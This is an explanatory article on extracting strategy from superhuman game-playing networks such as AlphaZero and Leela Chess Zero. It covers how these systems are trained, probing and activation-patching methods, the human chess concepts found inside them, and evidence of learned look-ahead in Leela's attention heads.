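# Extracting strategy, planning and look-ahead from superhuman game-playing networks

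## What would it mean to get strategy out of a game-playing network?

Many of the strongest chess and Go programs rely on neural networks that learned the game by playing against themselves. These programs beat every human player, but no one can simply read what their networks have learned, because it is stored in millions of numerical weights that were adjusted over millions of training games. Extracting strategy from such a network means working out what it has learned, by examining its internal computation as well as its moves, and stating the result in terms that a player could study and use.

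The problem is fairly new, because people wrote the knowledge in older programs by hand. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the design of those programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function tries out moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores each resulting position. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Stockfish, the champion chess engine of 2016, both followed that design. Stockfish's evaluation at that time was a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Anyone could read the code to see how Stockfish judged king safety, but AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, has no such code.

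### How AlphaZero works

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning*, describe a single algorithm that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. In chess the input is the position, coded as a stack of 119 grids of eight by eight. One grid marks the squares that hold the player's own pawns, another the opponent's knights, and so on for every kind of piece, for the current position and the seven before it. A few more grids record matters such as castling rights. A neural network with weights θ turns this input s into two outputs:

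(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The policy head produces p, a probability for each legal move. The value head produces v, a prediction of the game's result on a scale from −1 (the player to move loses) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (the player to move wins). A forward pass is one run of a position through the network's layers, without any search. Activations are the numbers the network computes during this pass.

AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. A procedure outside the network, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses the two outputs to explore possible continuations, and it does so in small steps called visits. Each visit starts at the current position and follows moves down a growing tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and MCTS adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. On the way down,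 MCTS picks at each position s the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability from the policy head, N(s) counts the visits to the position, N(s,a) counts those in which MCTS chose this move, and k is a constant. MCTS tries a move early if the policy head rates it highly. As the move's count rises, the second term shrinks, and MCTS keeps choosing the move only if its results are good. The policy head thus limits the breadth of the tree, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it, and the value head limits its depth, since MCTS can stop at a position and use the predicted value instead of playing on to the end. In training, AlphaZero used 800 visits per move, then chose each move with a probability proportional to its visit count.

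The games produced in this way are also the training data. For every position the system stores π, the share of visits that went to each move, and, once the game is over, the result z. An optimisation method called gradient descent then alters the weights in small steps to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value head towards the actual result of the game, the second pulls the policy head towards the visit shares, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. Suppose the policy head gave a knight move 20%, and MCTS found that the move led to good results and gave it 600 of its 800 visits. Training then pushes the 20% towards 75%, and the next search that meets a similar position starts from a better guess. The network improves because, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains, self-play uses search, so the new games are slightly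 better than those already in the training data.

Training AlphaZero to play chess took nine hours and 44 million games, on thousands of specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, and the finished version lost none of a hundred games against it. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests that its strength depended heavily on how the network selected moves.

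The superhuman player is the network and MCTS together, and the network alone is a good deal weaker. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a Lichess rating of over 2600 for one such network when it chooses each move in a single forward pass, which is very strong but within human reach. Part of the full system's superhuman strength therefore comes from calculation that no human could reproduce. In games against Stockfish at a minute per move, it searched millions of positions for each move. Humans might still be able to learn what the network contributes, which is its evaluation of which moves deserve attention and which side stands better.

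### The networks that researchers have opened

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's trained weights, so studies of its internals come from teams that include DeepMind staff. Outsiders mostly work on Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0), a volunteer project that began in 2018 as an open-source imitation of AlphaZero. Anyone can download its code and networks. Leela is also a strong player. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that their network design added more than 100 points to Leela's Elo rating (the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results), and that Leela then beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

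Go has two open programs, Leela Zero and KataGo. Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero in October 2017, working from DeepMind's published account of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Its input includes some features that Wu designed by hand, such as the liberties of a group of stones (the empty points next to it), so it did not quite learn from the rules alone. Volunteers have since contributed tens of millions of self-play games, and anyone can download the resulting networks from KataGo's training site.

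The remaining networks play Sokoban, a one-player puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives this as a reason why the game demands long-term planning. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), by Arthur Guez and colleagues, introduced the design that later work has studied, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM or DRC, and released the puzzle levels. A DRC is a recurrent network, meaning it carries some of its activations over from one step of the game to the next. The usual version runs through its three layers three times before each action, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. It plays without MCTS. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained its own copy,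 following the original recipe closely.

Much of the research depends on Leela's internal layout. AlphaZero and the early Leela networks were convolutional, meaning that in each layer every square takes in information from the squares next to it. Information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven layers to reach a1, at the other end of the long diagonal. This is a drawback in chess, where a bishop can cover that distance in one move. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes the team's switch to a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A language model treats a text as a row of tokens, roughly words or pieces of words, and attention heads pass information between any two of them. Leela's transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so an attention head can connect a1 with h8 directly. Many heads follow the moves of one kind of piece, linking squares a knight's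 move apart or squares on a shared diagonal.

The network is easier to interpret because every layer has a separate set of activations for each square of the board, such as e4 or h7. The policy head scores a move using only the final activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

### Four ways to arrive at the same move

In one endgame, White has a king on g1, a knight on d5 and pawns on f2, g2 and h3. Black has a king on g8, a rook on c8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and the best move is knight to e7, a fork that attacks the king and the rook at once. The king has to move out of check, and the knight then takes the rook. A network that gives this move a probability of 95% could have reached that figure in several ways.

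The network could be applying a heuristic, a rule that picks a move from features of the current position without working out what follows. The rule "prefer a knight move that gives check and also attacks a rook" would be enough to pick this move. That computation would not represent the king's escape or the capture on c8.

A network that looks ahead represents those later moves internally. Its activations include a representation of the knight landing on c8 two moves (one by each side) after the check, and its choice of the check depends on that representation.

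Learned search goes further because it compares several lines and evaluates where each one leads. Knight to f6 is also check, but the pawn on g7 takes the knight. A quiet king move leaves White with a knight against a rook. A network that searches would represent more than one of these lines and choose the check on e7 because that line ends best. It would do this within the forward pass, separately from MCTS.

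A plan is a sequence of intended actions, or an intermediate aim, that the network represents in advance and that shapes what it does. Suppose the knight moved from f4 to d5 one turn before giving check on e7, and the network already represented e7 as the knight's destination before the first move. The check then carries out an existing plan. A Sokoban network can keep such a plan in the activations it carries over from step to step. An AlphaZero-type chess network carries over only the past positions included in its input, so it would have to form the plan again every turn.

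We can't tell from the move alone which of these is going on. If a Black bishop is added on h4, where it guards e7, the check becomes a blunder. A network that still recommends it seems to be using the crude rule. But a network that avoids it may only have a better rule, which also checks whether the bishop's diagonal reaches the square. Heuristics can be elaborate, and they can be found deep inside very strong networks. Lc0's team found an attention head in the tenth layer that picks out the enemy pieces able to reach a given square, but it makes mistakes. In one position it picked out a Black knight on d4 as if it could go to f6, which is two squares away diagonally. The team guesses that the head combines two loose tests that are usually good enough: whether a piece is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away, and whether it is of a type that can reach the square from somewhere on the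 board.

A game-playing network could plausibly rely on heuristics or on look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues mention evidence that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which fits a large collection of heuristics. A forward pass also has a fixed number of layers, so the network cannot spend more computation on a harder position. However, training rewards the policy head for reproducing in one pass what MCTS found in 800 visits, and some internal look-ahead would be an obvious way to get closer. Research on Leela so far suggests a mixture. Jenner and colleagues report look-ahead in difficult tactical positions, and Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that this look-ahead covers more than one line. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports cases in which learned preferences override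 the look-ahead.

### Reading activations and changing them

Claims of this kind rest on a few tools. The simplest is the probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, use the bishop pair as their introductory example. They write the concept as a function that equals 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. In this literature, a concept is any property of positions or lines of play that can be expressed as such a function or as a direction in activation space. The researchers then run tens of thousands of positions from human games through AlphaZero, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum of those activations to predict the 1 or 0. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe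 does well on positions that weren't used to train it, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

The words "easily readable" matter because the board already determines whether a player has two bishops, so in a sense the information is in the input from the start. The network can't add to that information, but it can put it into a form that a simple probe can read. McGrath and colleagues therefore also train probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights, and count only the improvement over both.

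Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. The information might be a by-product that no later layer uses. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not causation. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to change something inside the computation and observe the effect on the output.

Activation patching does this with two positions. Here the clean position is the endgame above, and the corrupted one is the same endgame with the bishop on h4. The experimenter runs both through the network and saves the activations, then runs the clean position again, but at one layer replaces the activations on e7 with those from the corrupted run. If the probability of the knight check falls sharply, those activations carried something that the choice depended on. If patching a5 in the same way changes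 nothing, the effect is specific to e7 and not just a result of replacing activations. The two positions should be similar, because very different boards would differ in almost every activation. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes to each position and kept those that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. They reasoned that such changes affect whatever Leela computes and the weaker network does not.

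Ablation removes a component's contribution. Each attention head in Leela has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, which set how much information one square takes from another. In the endgame, a researcher could zero the single weight that carries information from c8, where the rook stands, to e7 and see how much the probability of the check falls. Jenner and colleagues ran experiments this narrow, zeroing one of about 1.5 million weights and comparing the effect with that of zeroing the other weights in the same head.

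Steering instead adds a vector to a layer's activations. A researcher might average the activations over positions in which the enemy king is under attack, subtract the average over quiet positions, and add the difference while the network processes a new, quiet position. If the policy head then shifts its probabilities towards attacking moves, that direction influences play, and the researcher has some idea of what it represents.

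### The idea of a microscope AI

"Microscope AI" is a name for the hope that people could learn a subject by looking inside a network. Many readers learned of it from *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a November 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Olah then led a team at OpenAI that worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In Hubinger's account, the proposal is to train a model on a body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and let people act on those insights instead of deploying the model. Applied to Google Translate, for example, a microscope would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the model, rather than just its translations. Olah did not expect this approach to compete well with systems that act for themselves. The post also includes a prediction that as models improve,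 their internal concepts will become clearer up to about human level, then stay crisp but grow increasingly alien. Superhuman game networks are already beyond human level in their games. When a reader asked about AlphaGo Zero, Olah said any answer was speculation, but he expected the network to contain abstractions that Go players lack and hoped that people could understand them with effort.

Game networks are a convenient place to try the proposal, although they don't match it exactly, because they are trained to choose moves and not merely to describe data. Researchers can measure whether a network plays better than the experts. A lead of 200 Elo points predicts a score of about 75%, and a few hundred games are enough to establish such a lead. Databases of master games and centuries of published theory record what humans know, so researchers can check a supposed discovery against them.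 Conventional chess engines already contain formulas for ideas like king safety and mobility, which McGrath and colleagues could use as concepts instead of inventing their own. Puzzle collections supply positions with a known principal variation, the line of best play for both sides, so a researcher who suspects look-ahead knows which future moves to look for.

What works for game-playing networks may not work in other subjects. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. But if nobody can get new knowledge out of a network in a game with fixed rules, exact scores and eager experts, there is little reason to expect it to be easier in medicine or economics.

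### What would count as success

In the full sense, getting strategy out of a network requires that the network contain the knowledge, that human experts lacked it, and that they can learn and use it.

A good move isn't enough to establish that the knowledge is in the network, because MCTS may have found the move by calculation. A probe isn't enough either, for the reason already given. The best evidence combines a readable representation with an intervention that changes play in the expected direction. The idea also has to be sound, since a network can consistently play according to a wrong one.

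Humans often already know the strategies that a superhuman network has learned. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human openings by itself and played them frequently at some stage of its training. This is impressive as learning, but it adds nothing to what chess players already knew. A candidate for new strategy has to be missing from the human record or contradict it.

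The last requirement concerns people more than networks. A player has learned strategy only if they can recognise when an idea applies in a position they have never seen and find the right move without the network's help. Memorising the network's move in one position teaches them only about that position. Ideally, learning the strategy would also help them win more games, but improvement against other strong humans is much harder to measure than a score on test positions.

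## How much human chess knowledge is inside a network that taught itself?

It makes sense to check how much human strategy is in the network before looking for strategy that humans lack. AlphaZero suits this test because it never saw a human game, whereas language models learn from human writing, so finding human concepts in them is not very surprising. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) makes this point about McGrath and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the first systematic study of the question. That study, co-written by Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, tested AlphaZero for well over a hundred human concepts.

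### A probe for every concept, layer and stage of training

Some of the concepts were terms from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, such as king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and threats. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, for example whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen or has a pawn pinned to the king. They used Stockfish 8, which was several versions old by then, to make their results comparable with those in *Game Changer*, a 2019 book about AlphaZero's games that had used the same version. Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation completely in 2023, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* notes, so later studies still rely on the old terms.

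The positions came from 100,000 human games, drawn at random from the ChessBase archive. For each numerical concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. The probe is a weighted sum:

g(z_d) = wᵀ[z_d, 1]

Here z_d is the list of activations at layer d, 16,384 numbers in all (256 for each square), w is the list of weights, and the extra 1 lets the probe add a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the weights that minimise, on average over the training positions,

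(g(z_d) − c(z₀))² + λ|w|

where c(z₀) is the true value of the concept in position z₀ and |w| adds up the sizes of all the weights. The second term makes the probe sparse. It pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe has to manage with a small share of the activations. Without that penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidents of the training positions and look better than it is.

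The score for a numerical concept is r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of yes and no positions and rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0.

They then trained a new probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this for copies of the network saved during a million training steps of 4,096 positions each. The scores for each concept form a surface that the paper calls a what–when–where plot, with the training step on one axis, the layer on the other, and the probe's score as the height. The two baselines mentioned earlier are layer 0 (the raw input) and step 0 (a network with random weights).

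### The order in which concepts appear

In many of the plots, scores stay low at every layer until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training, and then rise quickly. In the trained network, scores rise over roughly the first ten layers and then level off. A weighted sum can therefore recover a good deal of human chess knowledge from the first half of the network.

The pattern also appears in Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture. Hammersborg and Strümke reported in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) that these networks' plots for eight concepts, including check, doubled pawns and a threatened queen, were strikingly similar to AlphaZero's. Maia-2 is a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. *Playing Dumb* (2026) applies the same method to it, with 172 yes-or-no concepts, to see how its representations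 change with the rating.

To find out which concepts matter to the network's verdict on a position, McGrath and colleagues worked from the other end and tried to predict the output of the value head from human concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh(wᵀ[c, 1])

The list c holds the concept values for a position, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. In the simplest version, c contains only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens between the two sides. The fitted weights measure how much each piece counts towards AlphaZero's evaluation. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights divided by the pawn's weight approach the values that beginners learn (about 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen). Human players arrived at these values through centuries of practice, and AlphaZero did so without being given them, so they seem to be a fair summary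 of how material affects results.

A second version used six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material and space were the first to receive weight, at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had no detectable weight until after 8,000 steps and became important only from about 32,000, when probes also began to detect them well.

Kramnik reached a similar account by looking at games. Before he saw the other results, he compared versions of AlphaZero from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 of their games. Kramnik attributed this to the earlier version misjudging the value of material in complicated positions and losing pieces in bad exchanges. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. He thought the main difference here was king safety, because the weaker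 version underestimated its opponent's attacks, especially those that began with a sacrifice, and overestimated its own.

Between 64,000 and 128,000 training steps, Kramnik again saw progress in judging which attacks would work. The later version sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material. He saw less change in positional play and endgames. The later version is reported to have won 52 games, drawn 20 and lost 8, but the match had 100 games, so the exact score is uncertain. It would still be ahead if it had lost the other 20. Kramnik's assessment is one player's judgement, and he was a co-author, but he made it without knowing what the probes had found. His account matches the probe results in the order of learning, with material first and attack and defence afterwards.

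### A different route through the openings

AlphaZero ends up with many human concepts, but the record of opening moves suggests that it didn't learn them in the way humanity did. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy, which is 0 bits if White always plays the same move and rises as the choice spreads out. AlphaZero's policy head began training with 4.32 bits, the maximum for White's 20 legal first moves. After a million steps, the average had fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven moves.

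Human play instead became more varied. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone opened with the king's pawn to e4, and the entropy was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had grown to 1.87 bits in top-level play. The researchers acknowledge that the two histories are not quite comparable. Old databases contain the games of fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its time as a complete beginner. Its self-play games were also quick and deliberately randomised, which keeps its moves more varied.

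The network learned the main opening moves suddenly. Until about 25,000 training steps, the policy head gave all replies to e4 roughly equal probability, with about 20% going to the four classical ones combined (pawn to c5, c6, e5 or e6). By 60,000 steps, those four had 80%. During the same period, material's influence on the value head settled and mobility began to have an influence. The researchers suspect that the network could not recognise good openings before it had those concepts. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that one depended on the other.

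Separate training runs of AlphaZero came to prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop moves to b5 on the third move. Black's two main replies are pawn to a6 and knight to f6, the Berlin defence. Theory long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level, and many experts now regard the two as equal. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two runs gave the Berlin 92.8% and 88.9% of the probability and pawn to a6 less than 5%. The other two gave pawn to a6 89.2% and 85.8%, and the Berlin less than 8%.

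Someone learning strategy from only one of the runs could conclude that one reply is far better than the other, when another run would lead them to the opposite conclusion. The disagreement between runs supports the human view that neither move gives a clear advantage. But a strong preference in one network can be an accident of training, and checking for this requires comparing several networks.

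### Where human terms stop fitting

Stockfish's threats term became easier to read from AlphaZero's network as AlphaZero improved, then harder to read as it improved further. The material term followed a similar course in the later layers, where it became harder to read after about 100,000 training steps. These drops need some explanation because each layer adds its result to what it received from the layer before, so information tends to persist unless later layers overwrite it or mix it with something else.

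One explanation is that AlphaZero developed a better notion of a threat than the formula in Stockfish 8, and the two gradually diverged. That notion would be the kind of knowledge people hope to extract. But the network could also still contain the information in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum, or its later layers could have discarded the information after using it. The plots alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

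AlphaZero seems to compute something close to Stockfish's imbalance term, an adjustment for particular combinations of pieces, but then discard it rather than rely on it directly to evaluate a position. Probes could read the term in the early layers but not in the last one, and it had almost no weight in predicting the value head's output.

Human concepts become no easier to read after about layer ten, which is halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select the move or compute features that were not on their list of concepts. They began to explore the second possibility with non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no such list. It approximates a layer's activations over many positions as sums of a small number of recurring patterns. A person then looks at the squares and positions where each pattern is strong and tries to work out what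 they have in common. Some patterns had a clear chess meaning, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. They could be valuable strategic ideas, or by-products of a method that always returns patterns, whether or not they mean anything.

The researchers also examined the largest errors, the top 0.05%, made by a probe for Stockfish's total score at layer ten. In 12 of these positions the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula ignores the threat to the queen because Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's MCTS may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe's estimate was based on AlphaZero's activations, so it reflected the capture and differed from Stockfish's score.

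McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign of a minimal form of look-ahead. They add that the probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move keeps improving through the whole network, while most other probes level off. Both results show that the activations reflect what could happen on the next move, but not how they do so. A heuristic that assigns a lower value to any queen under attack would cause the same errors without representing the capture.

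### Is a readable concept also a used one?

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combines probes with tests of concepts in play to study an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board. Hex players have names for useful patterns. In a bridge, for example, two pieces are separated by two empty cells, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other. The researchers trained probes for nine such patterns, then set up boards on which the program would win if it used the pattern correctly and lose if it did not.

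By the end of training, the program passed these tests for all the patterns that help to build a chain. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. Good players never waste a move on a dead cell, but the program did so in about 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues think this may be because a wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided. Their lesson for anyone who hopes to learn from machines is that a very strong program may make little use of a concept that is provably correct and useful to people.

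The Hex study also showed that success in play began to improve before the probe results did, and that MCTS found the right moves before the policy head would have chosen them alone. The search seems to discover individual concepts first, and training then transfers them into the network, which is how AlphaZero's training should work in theory. The evidence is still incomplete because the researchers did not alter a representation to see whether the play changed with it.

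*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* takes a different approach to studying how a network uses concepts. It calculates how much the legal moves would change a concept such as king safety on average, weighting each move by the probability the network gives it. This measures what the network's move choices favour, whether or not a probe can find the concept in the activations.

### Concepts from players' own words

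Stockfish's terms and Hex patterns have been written as formulas, but much of what experts say about a game is vaguer. For *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected about 10,000 Go games with written comments by volunteer teachers. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain a given Go term. They did this for a network trained to imitate human games and for ELF OpenGo, which was trained by self-play.

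A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a position whose comment contains the word above one whose comment does not, so guessing scores 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. "Ko", a repeating capture, scored 0.80 in the imitating network and 0.86 in the self-taught one, while "force" scored only 0.58 in both. Across all the words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. Training on human games apparently did not make human terms easier to detect inside a network.

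These scores call for some caution, because a probe can predict a word from the circumstances in which people use it without detecting the idea behind it. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms, presumably because teachers tend to use it in certain kinds of position.

The teachers' terms were most readable in the later layers of both networks, while simple patterns that a rule can detect, such as a wall of stones, were most readable in the early layers. So the late layers of a game network are not necessarily foreign to human thinking. Some of what remains unexplained in AlphaZero might correspond to things that chess players talk about but have never turned into a formula.

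### When the starting position changes

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reached a bleaker conclusion. They probed a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations, not from self-play, so it is not a direct comparison with AlphaZero. The researchers chose six strategic concepts, trained probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on both ordinary chess and Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random arrangement. For Chess960 they had 240 positions, 40 for each concept, labelled by strong players. Their most accurate type of probe gave these results:

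| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance of the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advance of the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of 10–20%, but the full results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three types of probe. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network depends on memorised patterns and lacks a real grasp of the concepts. Its much weaker play in Chess960 fits that conclusion, but the drops could also come from the probes. A probe trained to detect knight outposts in ordinary games may have relied partly on features that usually accompany them, such as a castled king. Chess960 breaks up those associations, so the probe could do worse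 even if the network represents outposts perfectly well.

Training the probes on Chess960 positions alone did not restore the accuracy, but 240 positions are very few for training a probe. The probes may have had too little data in ordinary chess too. The most flexible of the three, a small neural network, reached only 57–67% in ordinary chess, though with enough examples it should have done at least as well as the simpler ones.

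The study also found that accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, not far above guessing. The researchers describe the deeper representations as increasingly alien. That is possible, but the late layers may instead be choosing a move, as McGrath and colleagues suggested for AlphaZero, and in Go, players' terms were easiest to find in the later layers.

Refining the probe would not settle what the late layers contain, because a probe needs labelled examples, and people can only label concepts they already have. A strategic idea that no player has noticed would not produce a high score anywhere, and would be mixed in with everything else in the network that human concepts fail to explain. McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether one could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) then searched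 AlphaZero for new concepts without starting from a list of human ones.

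## Does a chess network look ahead without running a search?

Some of what human concepts fail to explain in a chess network may be calculation. If the network chooses a move by following concrete lines within a forward pass, a player may have no general idea to learn from the move, only the line itself. McGrath and colleagues saw hints of such calculation in AlphaZero, but a simple rule about attacked queens could have produced them. Jenner and colleagues looked for better evidence in Leela, run without MCTS, using positions where the winning move makes sense only because of what follows it.

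### A knight sacrifice on g6

In the main example, it is White's turn. Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7, and White's queen controls the escape square g8. White moves a knight to g6, giving check, and Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

The researchers count each player's turn as one move, which chess players call a half-move or ply. The sacrifice is the first move, the capture is the second and the checkmate is the third, although a chess player would call this a mate in two. Later work on Leela's look-ahead uses the same count. A move's target square is the square where the piece lands, so the three target squares here are g6, g6 and h4.

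The puzzle comes from Lichess, a free chess site that uses a program to extract puzzles from games between people. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 of these puzzles and applied three filters. A much weaker network, with 390,000 weights to Leela's 109 million, had to give each of the player's winning moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela had to give each of them at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious and there was only one third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

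The first filter removes puzzles that simple rules can solve. The second removes puzzles that Leela gets wrong, because in those it may be representing any of many losing lines, and a researcher doesn't know which one to look for. Together the filters raise the share of sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% before filtering. The set is therefore useful for finding look-ahead but poorly suited to measuring how common it is, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela uses look-ahead in every position.

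Activation patching also needs a corrupted version of each puzzle. Leela normally receives past positions as well as the current one, and inventing a history for every altered board would have been awkward, so the researchers trained the network a little further until it played equally well from the current position alone. For each puzzle, a program then generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. It kept a board only if Leela's probability for the original winning move fell below 10% while the weak network's probability for that move hardly fell. It also discarded boards that were much better for the player than the original, since these often just offered a more attractive move, such as taking a free queen. Of the remaining boards, it chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

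In the example, a pawn on the altered square, h6, would block the rook on h4 from attacking the king on h8, so there would be no checkmate and White would have given up a knight for nothing. A rule such as "consider a knight check next to the king" would give the same answer on both boards.

### The square where the rook will land

The researchers patched one square at a time, at one layer, and measured the damage as the drop in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. On this scale, a fall from 50% to 13% and a fall from 90% to 58% are both drops of about 1.9.

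In the early layers, patching h6 does the most harm, as expected, since h6 is the only square where the two inputs differ. In the last layers, patching g6 does the most harm, because the policy head computes the knight move's score partly from the activations there. In the middle layers, patching h4 does the most harm, even though h4 is empty and no piece will move there until the third move.

Across the whole set of puzzles, patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the 61 other squares in each puzzle (leaving out the altered square and the first move's target) lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

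The example is also hard to explain with a rule about the current board. Before the sacrifice, a rook on h4 would not give check, because Black's pawn on h7 blocks it. The square matters only after that pawn captures on g6, so the activations on h4 seem to reflect a future position.

Patching the opponent's reply has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the other moves. This is surprising because a player who calculates has to consider replies. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The replies in their puzzles are nearly forced, so finding them may take little computation. Also, if patching suppresses the opponent's best defence, the first move doesn't become any worse.

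### Backwards from h4 to g6

If information about the mate is on h4 and the policy head reads g6, some part of the network must move that information between the squares. Jenner and colleagues patched Leela's 360 attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. They describe this as moving information backward in time, although everything happens within a single forward pass.

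They then set that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The order in which squares matter across layers is also consistent with look-ahead. The third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12 the first move's target square matters more.

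The effect is large in some puzzles but smaller in most, so L12H12 can't be the only route. The head may also be specialised, because the clear result applies mainly to sacrifices. In the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, the pattern reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more harm than zeroing the one that links the two target squares.

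Other heads seem to work forwards, from a future move to its consequences. By looking at which squares the heads connect, the researchers identified 22 that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could determine what a rook there would attack. To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for that type of piece, except to the square the piece comes from (d4 in the example), so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences.

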